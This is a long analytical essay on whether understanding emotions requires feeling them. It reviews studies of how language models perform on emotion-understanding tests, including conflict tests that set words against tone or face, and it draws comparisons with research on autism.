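Babies respond to other people's smiles and distress long before they can think about minds. The psychologist Peter Hobson argued that other people's feelings move a baby directly, without her having to infer them from faces, and that her idea of people as having feelings grows out of many such exchanges. In his view, a child who had never been moved by anyone would have no experience to connect with the word "sad".

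Even if Hobson is right about how children begin to understand emotions, adults may not need to feel something each time they recognise one, just as many people learn to count on their fingers and later add without them. Hobson also took autism as evidence for his view, because he thought early emotional contact goes differently in autistic children, but the research on how autistic people respond to others is too mixed to support this much.

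The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argues that doctors understand patients better when they resonate with them emotionally, because the feeling directs their attention. A doctor who picks up a patient's dread may notice that it rises when the patient mentions his daughter, and ask about her. A detached colleague could hear the same words and ask about the dosage. Schaich Borg and Read also cite an article by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, who argue that a clinician must consciously practise empathic attention to convey genuine care.

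This is a plausible account of how good doctors work. But it treats feeling as a way to notice what matters to the patient, and there could be other ways. An experienced nurse might ask about the daughter because she has seen many frightened parents. Shared feeling can also mislead when two people differ. A doctor who would dread the operation may not notice that her patient dreads the bill. For the same reason, simulation should work worst between people who express or experience emotions differently, such as some autistic and non-autistic people.

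The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that empathy is valuable to the person who receives it partly because the giver has chosen to devote limited time and feeling to that person in particular. A machine that can comfort everyone at once makes no such choice. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, are more hopeful and think that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives. Both arguments mainly concern what empathy does for the recipient. Even if Perry is right, someone who feels nothing might still explain accurately why a friend is upset.

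A deeper argument is that feeling lets people see why an emotion makes sense. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie argues that affective empathy is the foundation of empathetic understanding, and discusses a related account by the philosopher Olivia Bailey. Currie writes that without affective empathy we would be as cut off from other people as the unemotional Spock of *Star Trek*, and would always be puzzling over the reasons for their feelings.

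Spock could identify the cause of the man's anger by learning that people get angry when a brother steals from them. He could also learn that the anger is justified, because the man's brother betrayed him and harmed his child. But he might not grasp why betrayal matters so much. If nothing had ever mattered to Spock, he might use words such as "loss" and "betrayal" like terms in a game whose rules he knew but which he had no interest in winning.

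I think this is the best argument that understanding requires feeling, but it supports a narrower claim than premise 4. It is about someone to whom nothing has ever mattered, so it does not apply to a person who has loved and lost things but who, on one occasion, calmly works out what a stranger feels.

### The case that it does not

On a theory-based account, feeling an emotion can help someone gather evidence about it but is not part of knowing what it is. The practical test of understanding a man's anger is whether she can say what he feels and why, what would make it worse, and how he would react if the facts were different. If she can do this reliably, including in unfamiliar cases, it is hard to name a mistake about his anger that feeling it would correct.

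Schaich Borg and Read reach a similar position by asking what particular jobs require. They list 17 distinctions among definitions of empathy, such as whether the empathiser must be accurate, conscious or motivated to help, and apply them to three possible medical uses of AI. These include a system that answers patients' questions online and an assistant for elderly or disabled people that might remind them to take medicine or guide them home. They think the assistant needs some model of what the person feels, while the system that answers questions could benefit from one but may manage without it. They think neither needs feelings of its own. Schaich Borg and Read hold that ChatGPT has no way to feel sorry, but they point out that people responded well when it wrote that it was sorry to hear about bleach in someone's eye.

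The remaining use is as a care provider, such as a therapist, whose patients need to feel truly cared for. Schaich Borg and Read conclude that this system would need real feelings that respond to the patient's welfare and lead it to act. They say this follows from how they have described the job, and that later research may find that not all patients need it. Their analysis therefore cannot prove that care requires feeling, but it does show that someone can consistently believe that caring about a person requires feeling while knowing what that person feels does not.

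### Where premise 4 is true

Premise 4 is false of sorting, because labelling emotions accurately is sorting. It is also false of causal knowledge, because a person can have that knowledge without being moved. A correct label is still poor evidence that someone could explain or predict the man's anger. Testing that takes harder questions, such as what he would feel if the facts changed.

Understanding the man through simulation requires affective engagement if it means reproducing his anger in oneself, because feeling that anger is a form of engagement. But someone who only imagines his situation and reasons through what she would do in it may feel very little.

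To know what anger is like, a person must have felt anger or something close to it, but need not be angry now. Premise 4 as stated is therefore also false for this sense of understanding. It would be much more plausible if it were about someone who has never felt anything. That version would not apply to autistic people, who do have feelings, and it would apply to language models only if it were shown separately that they have never felt anything.

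Premise 4 is most clearly true of concern. Affective engagement includes motivation, so a person who is not engaged at all has no wish to help. But people don't usually call the lack of that wish a failure to understand. Most people who heard what the brother did would say that he understood exactly how the man would feel, and that his understanding makes what he did worse.

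## What emotion tests measure in language models

Most evidence that language models understand emotions comes from test scores. A score measures how often a model's answers match an answer key, so its meaning depends on where the key came from and how else a test-taker could reach the same answers.

### Where the answer key comes from

Most items in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) describe a situation in two or three sentences and offer five emotion words. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief.

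The STEU's answer key comes from appraisal theory, which links relief to the end of something unpleasant. Alfonso might also feel joy, or regret if the supervisor had promised him a promotion, but neither answer earns credit. The correct answer is the emotion the theory predicts for a typical person, given very little information. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which Dalal and colleagues gave the STEU to language models and asked people to judge some of the "wrong" answers, some of which seemed reasonable.

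Other tests rely on experts, or on a majority vote among people who read the same text. A vote requires no theory of emotion, but voters often disagree. In *Granularity paradox*, five people labelled the emotions in texts using five different lists of emotion words. Their agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 depending on the list, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Many careful readers may therefore have rejected the label that wins such a vote.

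Researchers can also ask the person who had the feeling what it was. That person knows things that no reader does, although people with alexithymia may struggle to name what they felt. Some tests, such as EQ-Bench 3, have no answer key. In EQ-Bench 3, models act out difficult conversations, and another language model judges which did better.

### Five tests and six models

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave the STEU and four other tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

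| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion someone feels, or what caused it | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | Cues typical of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The best action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | One's own thoughts when upset at work | Research on coping | 86% | 56% |
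| GECo Management | One's own response to an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two tests mainly measure labelling, and the models led by 18 points on each. They led by 26 to 30 points on the other three. Part of that larger gap may arise because the two GECo tests ask people what they would think or do. Someone who admits they would blame themselves loses points, even if they know it won't help. These tests therefore measure people's habits as well as their knowledge, but it is unclear what habits a model could be reporting.

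The size of the lead also depends on which people the models are compared with. The 60% on the STEU comes from 200 Australian undergraduates. *Heartificial Intelligence* uses 118 psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71%. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. All three models also got perfect scores on a test about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the highest-scoring human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds.

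Items that people found easy also tended to be easy for the models, with a correlation of 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. But the same correlation would appear if some situations have a conventional emotion that most people would choose and most writers would mention.

### Tests written by ChatGPT

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, including the answers. It had just worked through the original items, and the experimenters had told it the correct answers to those it got wrong. Across five experiments, 467 people then took an original test and its new version.

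People averaged 62% on the original tests and 63% on ChatGPT's versions, but their scores differed widely on some of the individual tests. They scored 69% on the original STEM and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was evidently too easy. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version. Those new items may have been subtle, or ChatGPT's answer key may have been wrong. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, because ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers.

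People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on the new version. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.46 (the separate correlation for item difficulty was also 0.46), ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. At 0.46, one score accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other, which is not much for two versions of the same test.

Some of the tests are not very consistent. Psychologists measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who do well on some items also do well on the rest. Alpha was 0.41 for the short form of the STEU and only 0.11 for ChatGPT's version. When alpha is that low, a total score is a poor measure of any single ability.

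The participants also took a vocabulary test. Their scores on it had an average correlation of 0.24 with the original emotion tests and 0.14 with the new ones, so vocabulary accounted for about 6% and 2% of the variation in emotion test scores. In people, then, these tests measure much more than vocabulary. But all the participants were native English speakers who presumably knew what "relief" means, so the result shows only that knowing rarer words gives people little advantage. It doesn't show how well a person or a program could score just by knowing which words usually go with which situations.

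In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article about the study, Schlegel and colleagues argue that solving and writing such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding". Writing an item does take some causal knowledge and not just sorting, because the situation has to bring about the intended emotion and the other options have to be worse answers. However, ChatGPT had the originals as examples, and the experimenters revised their instructions until its items had the right form. The varying quality of the new tests suggests that its causal knowledge was useful but patchy.

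### Newer models on harder questions

Newer models do not always get such high scores. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 items that experts had written in both English and Chinese. On the questions with a fixed answer key, GPT-5 averaged 54% in English and 63% in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 57% and 64%. These models are generally stronger than the ones Schlegel and colleagues tested, so the lower scores probably come from harder questions or more debatable answers in the key.

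All nine models did better in Chinese, including those from American companies. If the items measured only knowledge of emotions, the language should matter little, at least for models fluent in both. Perhaps the answer key fits the Chinese wording better.

The scores also poorly predicted how well the models handled conversation. GPT-5 came second on the Chinese questions but last when Lv and colleagues compared how the models talked with people about their feelings. In one example, a wife had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 may well have identified that she was hurt, but it acknowledged her feelings only briefly before listing communication strategies.

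### Predicting the writer's own word

In all these tests, the correct answer is what someone else thinks a character feels. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead used people's own words for their feelings. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writers named their emotions, removed the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. The dataset, EXPRESS, contains 251 different emotion words.

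In one post, the writer has just got a part in a film and is "Feeling ___" because the director doesn't know that the writer has never acted. The missing word is "afraid", but the post also contains the word "scared", which reveals the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by using texts that contain no emotion words.

GPT-4o produced the writer's exact word 31% of the time. This standard is harsh, since "furious" counts as wrong if the writer put "angry". Shu and colleagues therefore also compared which of eight basic emotions, such as fear and joy, people associate with each word, and whether they associate it with positive or negative feeling. GPT-4o's word had all the same associations as the writer's only 39% of the time. Showing GPT-4o four similar posts with the answers filled in raised this to 44%.

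A much smaller and older model, RoBERTa, matched the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o did. RoBERTa has about 125 million adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it specifically to fill in missing words. Guessing the exact word probably depends heavily on knowing which words people tend to use in a given sentence, so RoBERTa's score is weak evidence that it understands emotions as well as GPT-4o. The larger models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", and often wrote "grateful" where a person had written "thankful".

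A model's answer can also differ from the writer's without being wrong. Shu and colleagues chose 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer clearly differed, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without telling them who had chosen each word. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. All three agreed on only about a third of the posts. When they chose the writer's word, they often did so because it fitted the details of the post, whereas GPT-4o's word more often fitted the textbook definition of an emotion.

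This result makes sense because the writer and the experts had different evidence. A writer's choice of words can reflect a bad week she doesn't mention or her own habits of speech. Observers all have only the text, so they can agree with one another more easily than with her. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) reports the same pattern in speech. Observers agreed with each other more than with the speakers, and programs trained on observers' labels did worse when predicting what speakers said about their own emotions.

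People also find it difficult to identify a writer's emotions from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. They compared these labels with the writers' own using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader names emotions the writer didn't name or misses ones the writer did. The models averaged 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer and 0.28 for less similar strangers. A low score against a writer's own labels therefore doesn't show that models read people worse than people do.

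In the most recent comparison, *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 Americans held 200 live conversations with chatbots and marked changes in their own mood with words from a standard list of 20. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then tried to predict these marks. Ten of them had F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.14. The list contains near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous", but even with partial credit for close answers, the best model scored only 0.28. In a pilot, three people predicted the participants' preferences and judgements of the chatbot about as well as the models did, but *AttuneBench* reports no human score for predicting the mood marks.

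The models' partial-credit score was also lower for participants with a psychiatric or neurodevelopmental diagnosis, such as depression, ADHD or autism (0.20, compared with 0.31 for the rest). Only five people had a diagnosis, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the gap. But we would expect such a gap if models learn how people typically express emotions, and non-autistic people have similar trouble reading autistic faces.

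### Asking a model about its feelings

*Heartificial Intelligence* combined tests like the STEU with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often statements about their feelings towards others are true of them. Psychology students averaged about 45 points on the questionnaire. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while five other models scored 0. The paper concludes that language models have high cognitive empathy but low affective empathy, the combination that the argument from compensation depends on.

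The scores of 0 are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 statements worth up to 4 points each, and for half of them, agreeing lowers the score. Someone who answers "never" to everything should therefore get 32 points, and someone who answers at random should get about 32 on average. To get 0, a model would have to pick the least caring answer every time, switching between "never" and "always" as the wording required. TinyLlama, one of the models that scored 0, is unlikely to have done this, since it got only 24% on the STEU, where guessing would get 20%. The experimenters may have counted refusals as zero, or added up the answers without reversing the scores for half the statements. Either mistake could also have lowered the scores of the larger models.

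Even with correct scoring, the questionnaire would be hard to interpret. A woman who reports that other people's misfortunes upset her may be flattering herself or lack insight, but she has a history of being upset or not, which her answer can describe more or less accurately. The experimenters told the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. A model's reply depends on how its developers trained it to talk about itself and on the role it has been told to play. A model trained to deny having feelings will tend to score low, but it might score much higher if told to answer as a devoted nurse.

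*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the statements, knew how the scoring worked and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. An empathy score, whether low or high, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has feelings.

### Other ways to get a high score

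A model might do well on an emotion test because its training data included the test, a problem known as contamination. Anyone can download the full lists of STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items. A model trained on text that pairs the item about Alfonso's supervisor with the word "relief" could answer that item correctly without understanding relief.

The wording of the options can also help a test-taker choose correctly. Every GECo Regulation item lists two helpful thoughts and two unhelpful ones, and asks the test-taker to pick two. In one item, a boss complains after the test-taker has finished a big project. The options include remembering the client's praise and deciding that the boss is always unfair. A test-taker who always picked the two calmest thoughts would probably do well without reading the scenarios. Researchers could check for this by showing models only the options and measuring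 how far their scores fell.

A more basic objection is that psychologists have validated these tests only on people. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not show that the robot had died.

They make the objection precise with a standard model of how tests work:

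answer = α + λ × trait + noise

The trait is what the test is supposed to measure, such as skill at understanding emotions. For each item, α is the baseline, which reflects how easy the item is, and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Two groups' scores can be compared as measures of the same trait only if α and λ are the same for both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. If models answer an item from memory, its λ is close to zero for them, and a correct answer is no evidence of the trait. Sühr and colleagues report that personality questionnaires fail this kind of check because models' answers do not vary together the way people's do. On the five emotion tests, item difficulty for people and for models has a correlation of 0.46, which shows some similarity but much less than invariance would require.

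How much this matters depends on what someone concludes from the score. The test directly samples the task of choosing the right emotion for a short story, and 81% is a good score on that task however the model achieved it. Calling the result "emotional intelligence" is harder to justify. A person who scores 81% is probably also fairly good at noticing that a friend is upset and knowing when to stop giving advice, because these abilities tend to go together in people. GPT-5's conversations suggest that they need not go together in a model.

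A model can do well on one emotion test and poorly on another that seems closely related. *Heartificial Intelligence* also tested three models on photographs of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83%, above the human average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched psychology students on written situations, recognised only 6% of the happy eyes, compared with 70% for people.

### Why memorisation is not enough

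Memorised answers are still unlikely to explain most of the models' success. Copyright protects the original GECo Regulation items, so they should be harder to find online than the STEU. If the models depended on having seen the answers, their lead should have been smallest on these items, but it was 30 points, one of their largest. Copies may still have reached the training data, however, and the calm wording of the right answers may have helped the models.

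Schlegel and colleagues had 434 people compare the 105 new test situations that ChatGPT wrote with the originals, and 88% of the new ones did not closely resemble any original. The closest matches mostly shared a theme, such as losing touch with a colleague, and differed in the details. This is further evidence against memorization, because a program that had only stored the old items could not have written the new ones. It also matters that six models from several companies did well on five tests that differed in format and in how their answer keys were derived.

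The EXPRESS results suggest that exposure to a text does not guarantee the right answer. The posts had been public on Reddit, some since 2009, and the models may well have seen many of them in training with the emotion word in place, but they still usually failed to reproduce it.

Even a model that has not memorised the test items could answer them in many different ways. It could have learned from thousands of stories that people feel relieved when an unpleasant boss leaves, and apply this rule to Alfonso. That is real knowledge about emotions, and many people probably answer the item in the same way. But a model that relied only on this rule would fail if the story added that the supervisor had been the only manager who opposed firing him.

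## Tests that reveal which cues a model uses

A test-taker who relies on a rule about bad bosses and one who works out what the supervisor's departure means for Alfonso would both answer "relief" on the original item. More items like it would not distinguish them. With the added detail about Alfonso's job, the second test-taker would probably switch to "fear".

A test item is informative only if two ways of solving it give different answers. Conflict tests are made up of such items. For example, a speaker may say "Congratulations" in a furious voice. Psychologists gave tests like this to autistic people, and AI researchers now use similar ones to study models.

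### Why conflict items are informative

Suppose a model listens to recorded sentences and names each speaker's emotion. It might go by the words or by the tone of voice. In ordinary recordings the two agree, and either route gets 90% of the answers right. In conflict recordings the tone is the better guide, so going by the words gets only 30% right and going by the tone gets 70%. (These numbers are invented.)

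If the model gets nine out of ten ordinary recordings right, that result is equally likely on either route and favours neither. Now suppose it gets eight out of ten conflict recordings right. To compare the routes, we divide the probability of this result if the model goes by the tone by its probability if the model goes by the words:

(0.7⁸ × 0.3²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) = (0.7 / 0.3)⁶ ≈ 161

The result favours tone by about 161 to 1. The exponent is six because the two wrong answers cancel two of the eight right ones. Someone who had thought the words route ten times as likely beforehand should now think the tone route about 16 times as likely. Five right answers out of ten would have favoured neither route.

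This calculation assumes that the items are independent and that there are only two routes. A model could take a third route by noticing that the words and the tone disagree, then guessing the opposite of what the words suggest. If this strategy got 80% of conflict recordings right, it would explain a score of eight out of ten slightly better than the tone route does. A conflict test can therefore give strong evidence against one route without showing which of the others a model uses.

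A model's wrong answers help show which cues it uses. If it relies on the words, its mistakes should match them, such as calling the furious "Congratulations" happy, while a model that is merely confused should make all kinds of mistakes. In the experiment by Grossman and colleagues, the autistic children's mistakes typically matched the printed word.

### Words against tone of voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested five models that accept sound and one that reads only text. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions and recordings that average 3.5 seconds.

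In some of the recordings, actors say neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in various emotional tones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly 35% of the time from the sound alone, the best score of the five models. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 17%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34%, but fell to 20% when it also received a transcript. The words were already in the recording, so the transcript added no information, and it probably made the model more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 42% with the transcript.

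The conflict items are 381 questions about sarcastic clips from television shows. The models that heard the clips scored between 36% and 43%, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 39%. Chen and colleagues also calculated what each model would score if its answers were shuffled among the clips. For each emotion, they multiplied how often the model gave that answer by how often that answer was correct, and added the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's shuffled answers would have scored 23%, well below the 43% it scored with both sound and transcript, so it must have used something in the clips rather than just guessing.

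The models labelled a large share of the sarcastic clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker felt. A model that relied on the literal meaning of the words would often have labelled a sarcastic compliment as happy. The models seem to have detected the sarcasm and then chosen an emotion typical of it, much like the trick in the invented example. They may not have needed the tone for this, because people can often spot sarcasm in print.

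The last group of recordings contains laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The models scored between 16% and 23%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 33%. Like the hums that Stewart and colleagues played to autistic adults, these recordings had no words to distract the listener, so the models seem to get little from the voice itself. In the experiment by Grossman and colleagues, by contrast, the autistic children named plain faces as well as the other children did, so their mistakes on the conflict items needed another explanation. Because the models were already poor at reading voices, their low scores on sarcasm are only weak evidence that they can read the tone but rely on the words instead.

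Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, made recordings in which tone and words conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the situations and a speech program produced the voices. In one recording, a soldier about to go on a suicide mission tells his parents in a terrified voice that he loves them. In another, a hitman reports without emotive words that he has completed a job, but sounds sad because the target was an old friend. Twelve people checked the recordings and removed those in which the tone did not clearly convey the intended emotion, leaving 378 in Chinese and English.

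Existing programs did much worse on these recordings than on standard ones. HuBERT, a program that learned from recorded speech, scored 80% on one standard set but only 33% on these recordings. However, a classifier turns HuBERT's output into emotions, and the experimenters had trained it on other recordings from that same standard set. A fairer comparison uses two sets of ordinary emotional speech that they had kept out of the training.

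| Program | Ordinary speech (Emo-Emilia) | Ordinary speech (EmoDB) | Conflict recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 34% | 53% | 33% |
| Whisper | 51% | 69% | 47% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 88% | 35% |

HuBERT and Whisper did almost as well on the conflict recordings as on the ordinary speech in Emo-Emilia, so much of their apparent collapse may come from unfamiliar recordings. Whisper was trained to turn speech into text, and Peng and colleagues suspected that the meaning of the words influences such programs. Yet Whisper did better on the conflict recordings than any other existing program they tried.

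The two Qwen models, which are language models that accept sound, lost at least half their accuracy. We would expect this if they relied on the words, but the artificial voices may have made the emotions harder for them to recognize, or their developers may have trained them on some of the ordinary recordings. Each conflict recording is labeled with the emotion its words suggest, so counting how many wrong answers match that label would help to distinguish these explanations.

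Passing this test would show that a model can detect fear in a voice when the words are loving. It would not show that the model understands why a soldier might be afraid while telling his parents he loves them, because it is given only the sentence and not the story behind it. The conflict also differs from the one the autistic children faced. The printed word they saw was a possible answer but no evidence about the person pictured, whereas a speaker's words are usually evidence of how she feels, and a listener who ignored them would often be wrong.

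### Adding the face

Films and television offer a third cue, the speaker's face. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,500 clips into three equal groups. In one group, both the face and the soundtrack fit the character's true emotion. In another, only the face does, and in the remaining group, only the soundtrack does. In one clip, a man's wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. He speaks calmly, but his face shows his grief.

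Emotion-LLaMA, a model built for recognising emotions, scored 60% on clips where the soundtrack was the better guide and 48% on clips where the face was. The likely reason is an imbalance in the model's input rather than anything about emotion. The model receives 256 tokens of video for every token of sound, and Han and colleagues suggest that it favours the sound because the useful details of a face are spread thinly over so many tokens. To test this, they trained versions of the model with the sound token copied up to 256 times. When the numbers of tokens were equal, the model did better on the clips where the face was the better guide, although the copies contained no new information.

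The grouping of the clips is less certain. GPT-4o labelled the face and the soundtrack separately, and Emotion-LLaMA labelled the clip as a whole. When the face and the soundtrack differed, Emotion-LLaMA's label decided which of them counted as the true emotion. Three people checked all the labels, but Emotion-LLaMA leans towards sound, which makes it an odd choice for deciding between the two. Grossman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only what expression a face showed, not what the person really felt.

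*EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on human labels instead. Each of its 4,000 clips, half of them in Chinese and half in English, has separate labels for the text, the voice, the video and the whole clip. The labels run in five steps from negative to positive, so the test measures whether a model can tell good feelings from bad ones, but not whether it can tell anger from fear.

They measured each cue's contribution by testing every combination of the three and averaging how much accuracy rose when that cue was added. Video accounted for about a third of the total gain when all the cues agreed, but only about a fifth when at least one contradicted the overall label. In clips with a single misleading cue, models were most often right when the text was among the correct cues, and least often when the video was. Favouring text is partly sensible, because the text labels in these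 clips match the overall labels more closely than the labels for the other cues do.

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored almost as well when the cues conflicted (56%) as when they agreed (60%). But in many conflict clips, two of the three cues still point to the right answer, so a model can do well by following the majority. Passing therefore shows that a model can answer correctly despite one misleading cue, but it doesn't show which cue the model relies on.

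A preference for text may not be stable. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied factual questions rather than emotions. They gave 13 models passages that contradicted the models' answers from memory. Each passage appeared either as text or as a picture of that text. Earlier researchers found that models favor text over images, but here several models followed the picture more often. The largest difference was in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 43 on a scale from −100 (follows only text) to 100 (follows only pictures). A model that followed half of the pictures and a fifth of the texts would get that score.

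Lee and colleagues gave models a text and a picture that supported two different wrong answers. The order of the two often affected the models' preference more than the format did. On one of the two datasets, 8 of the 13 models switched preference when the order changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, strongly favoured whichever came second. If an emotion test always put the transcript last, researchers could mistake a preference for the later input for a preference for words.

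### Emotions that people hide

A text-only model can't hear tone or see a face, but a character's words can still conflict with her situation. Lv and colleagues included 60 items of this kind in each language of their benchmark. In one, Mary has found out that her husband secretly deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he denies it, she says that he and his ex are chatting so happily and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" Taken literally, her question is a considerate offer, but the answer key lists her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger.

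In 60 other items, people describe their feelings more openly. All nine models did worse on the hidden emotions than on these, in both languages. In Chinese, GPT-5 fell from 67% to 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 67% to 48%. In English, GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on hidden emotions, at 38%.

The drop is large, but the hidden items also differ from the open ones in other ways. The open items are stories told by one person, while the hidden ones are conversations in which the model has to keep track of who wants what. Mary's line is in awkward English, which may partly explain why the English scores are so low. The models also had to choose from 62 emotions and match the answer key exactly, although some of the keyed answers are debatable. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and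 the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered "grievance" instead of the keyed "aversion/dissatisfaction", but a person treated like this might well feel aggrieved.

The models evidently detected that the junior employee was unhappy but misjudged whether the remark was wounded or defiant. If they had taken the words literally, they would have interpreted the remark as a polite request for advice. Their mistake was over a fine distinction, unlike the mistakes that the mismatched words produced in autistic children.

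Passing would show that a model can use the situation to interpret a sentence non-literally. But the model doesn't have to notice that Mary's statement hides an emotion, because the question includes this information. A model could also learn from fiction that excessive politeness after a betrayal means anger.

In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026), Wang and Zhou point out that a person's face and words may disagree for reasons other than concealment: mixed feelings, the context, or the way she normally expresses herself. The last possibility matters for autistic people, whose expressions non-autistic observers often misread. A program that treated every mismatch as concealment could conclude that an autistic woman with a flat voice was hiding something when she had just said how she felt.

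Wang and Zhou propose to record separately the emotion a person shows, the emotion she has and whether she is concealing it. The last two would need her own report or some other independent evidence. Their paper is a research plan with no results, but it identifies a weakness in tests built from acted or edited clips. Editing a sad face in a video to look neutral creates a conflict between cues, but it doesn't mean that anyone tried to hide sadness.

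### Changing how a person sees the event

All these tests end with a label, but *CAREBench* (2026), by Sun, Gross and colleagues, also tests the steps that are supposed to lead to it. They based their dataset on appraisal theory and collected it in four stages.

1. A person described a recent event that had affected them emotionally, and a chatbot assembled their answers into a short story.
2. The person explained how they saw the event, including how much it mattered, how certain things were, whether it fitted what they wanted, how much control they had and who was responsible.
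3. The person rated 22 more specific appraisals on a five-point scale.
4. The person rated how strong their positive and negative emotions were and chose as many emotion words as applied.

This produced 1,000 stories in the narrators' own terms. For 500 of them, five other people read each story and completed the last three steps as they thought the narrator would. The researchers could then compare models with human observers who had the same information.

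The six models tested included two large commercial ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two much smaller general ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The other two had extra training, PsyLLM on counselling conversations and EmoLLaMA on emotion data. Five of the six matched the narrators' negative emotions better than the human observers did. By the same measure, all six did worse than the observers on positive emotions, and the models often missed hope and gratitude.

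In the most informative experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the story the same and changed the explanation. They chose stories for which the narrator and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale. For example, a woman might write that she missed a promotion and could have done nothing about it, while an observer thinks she could have asked for feedback and applied again. They gave the model each story with the narrator's explanation, then with the observer's, and checked whether its predictions changed in the same direction as the two people's ratings. A model that had only linked missed promotions with disappointment would probably give similar answers both times.

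| | Match with narrators' negative emotions (F1) | Change in predicted appraisals when the explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | Moderate to strong for most appraisals |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | Moderate to strong for most appraisals |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | Moderate to strong for most appraisals |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | Weaker |
| PsyLLM | 0.59 | Weaker |
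| EmoLLaMA | 0.53 | Almost none |

Llama and PsyLLM chose negative emotion words more accurately than the human observers, but their appraisals and emotion words changed only slightly when the explanations changed. Accurate labels are therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the appraisals that are supposed to produce them. The models that labelled best were also the most sensitive to the changed explanations, but labelling scores did not reflect how much the models differed in sensitivity, since Llama's labelling score is only about 0.02 below Qwen's.

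The stronger models also responded much as appraisal theory predicts. Changes in how much the event mattered, and in whether it fitted what the person wanted, had the clearest effect on the emotion words. According to the theory, these appraisals largely determine whether someone feels good or bad. The models had more trouble with control, certainty and responsibility when they had to infer them from the story alone. Those appraisals help distinguish between bad feelings, such as anger and sadness in the college-fund story.

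A model that passes this test has shown that it can adjust its predictions to a new view of an event, which a fixed link between situations and emotion words would not allow. But the wording of the explanations may reveal much of the answer. If the observer writes that the woman could have applied again, rating her control as higher takes little more than careful reading. An explanation may also mention an emotion directly. Failing is ambiguous too, since a small model might ignore the explanation just because the story already suggests an answer.

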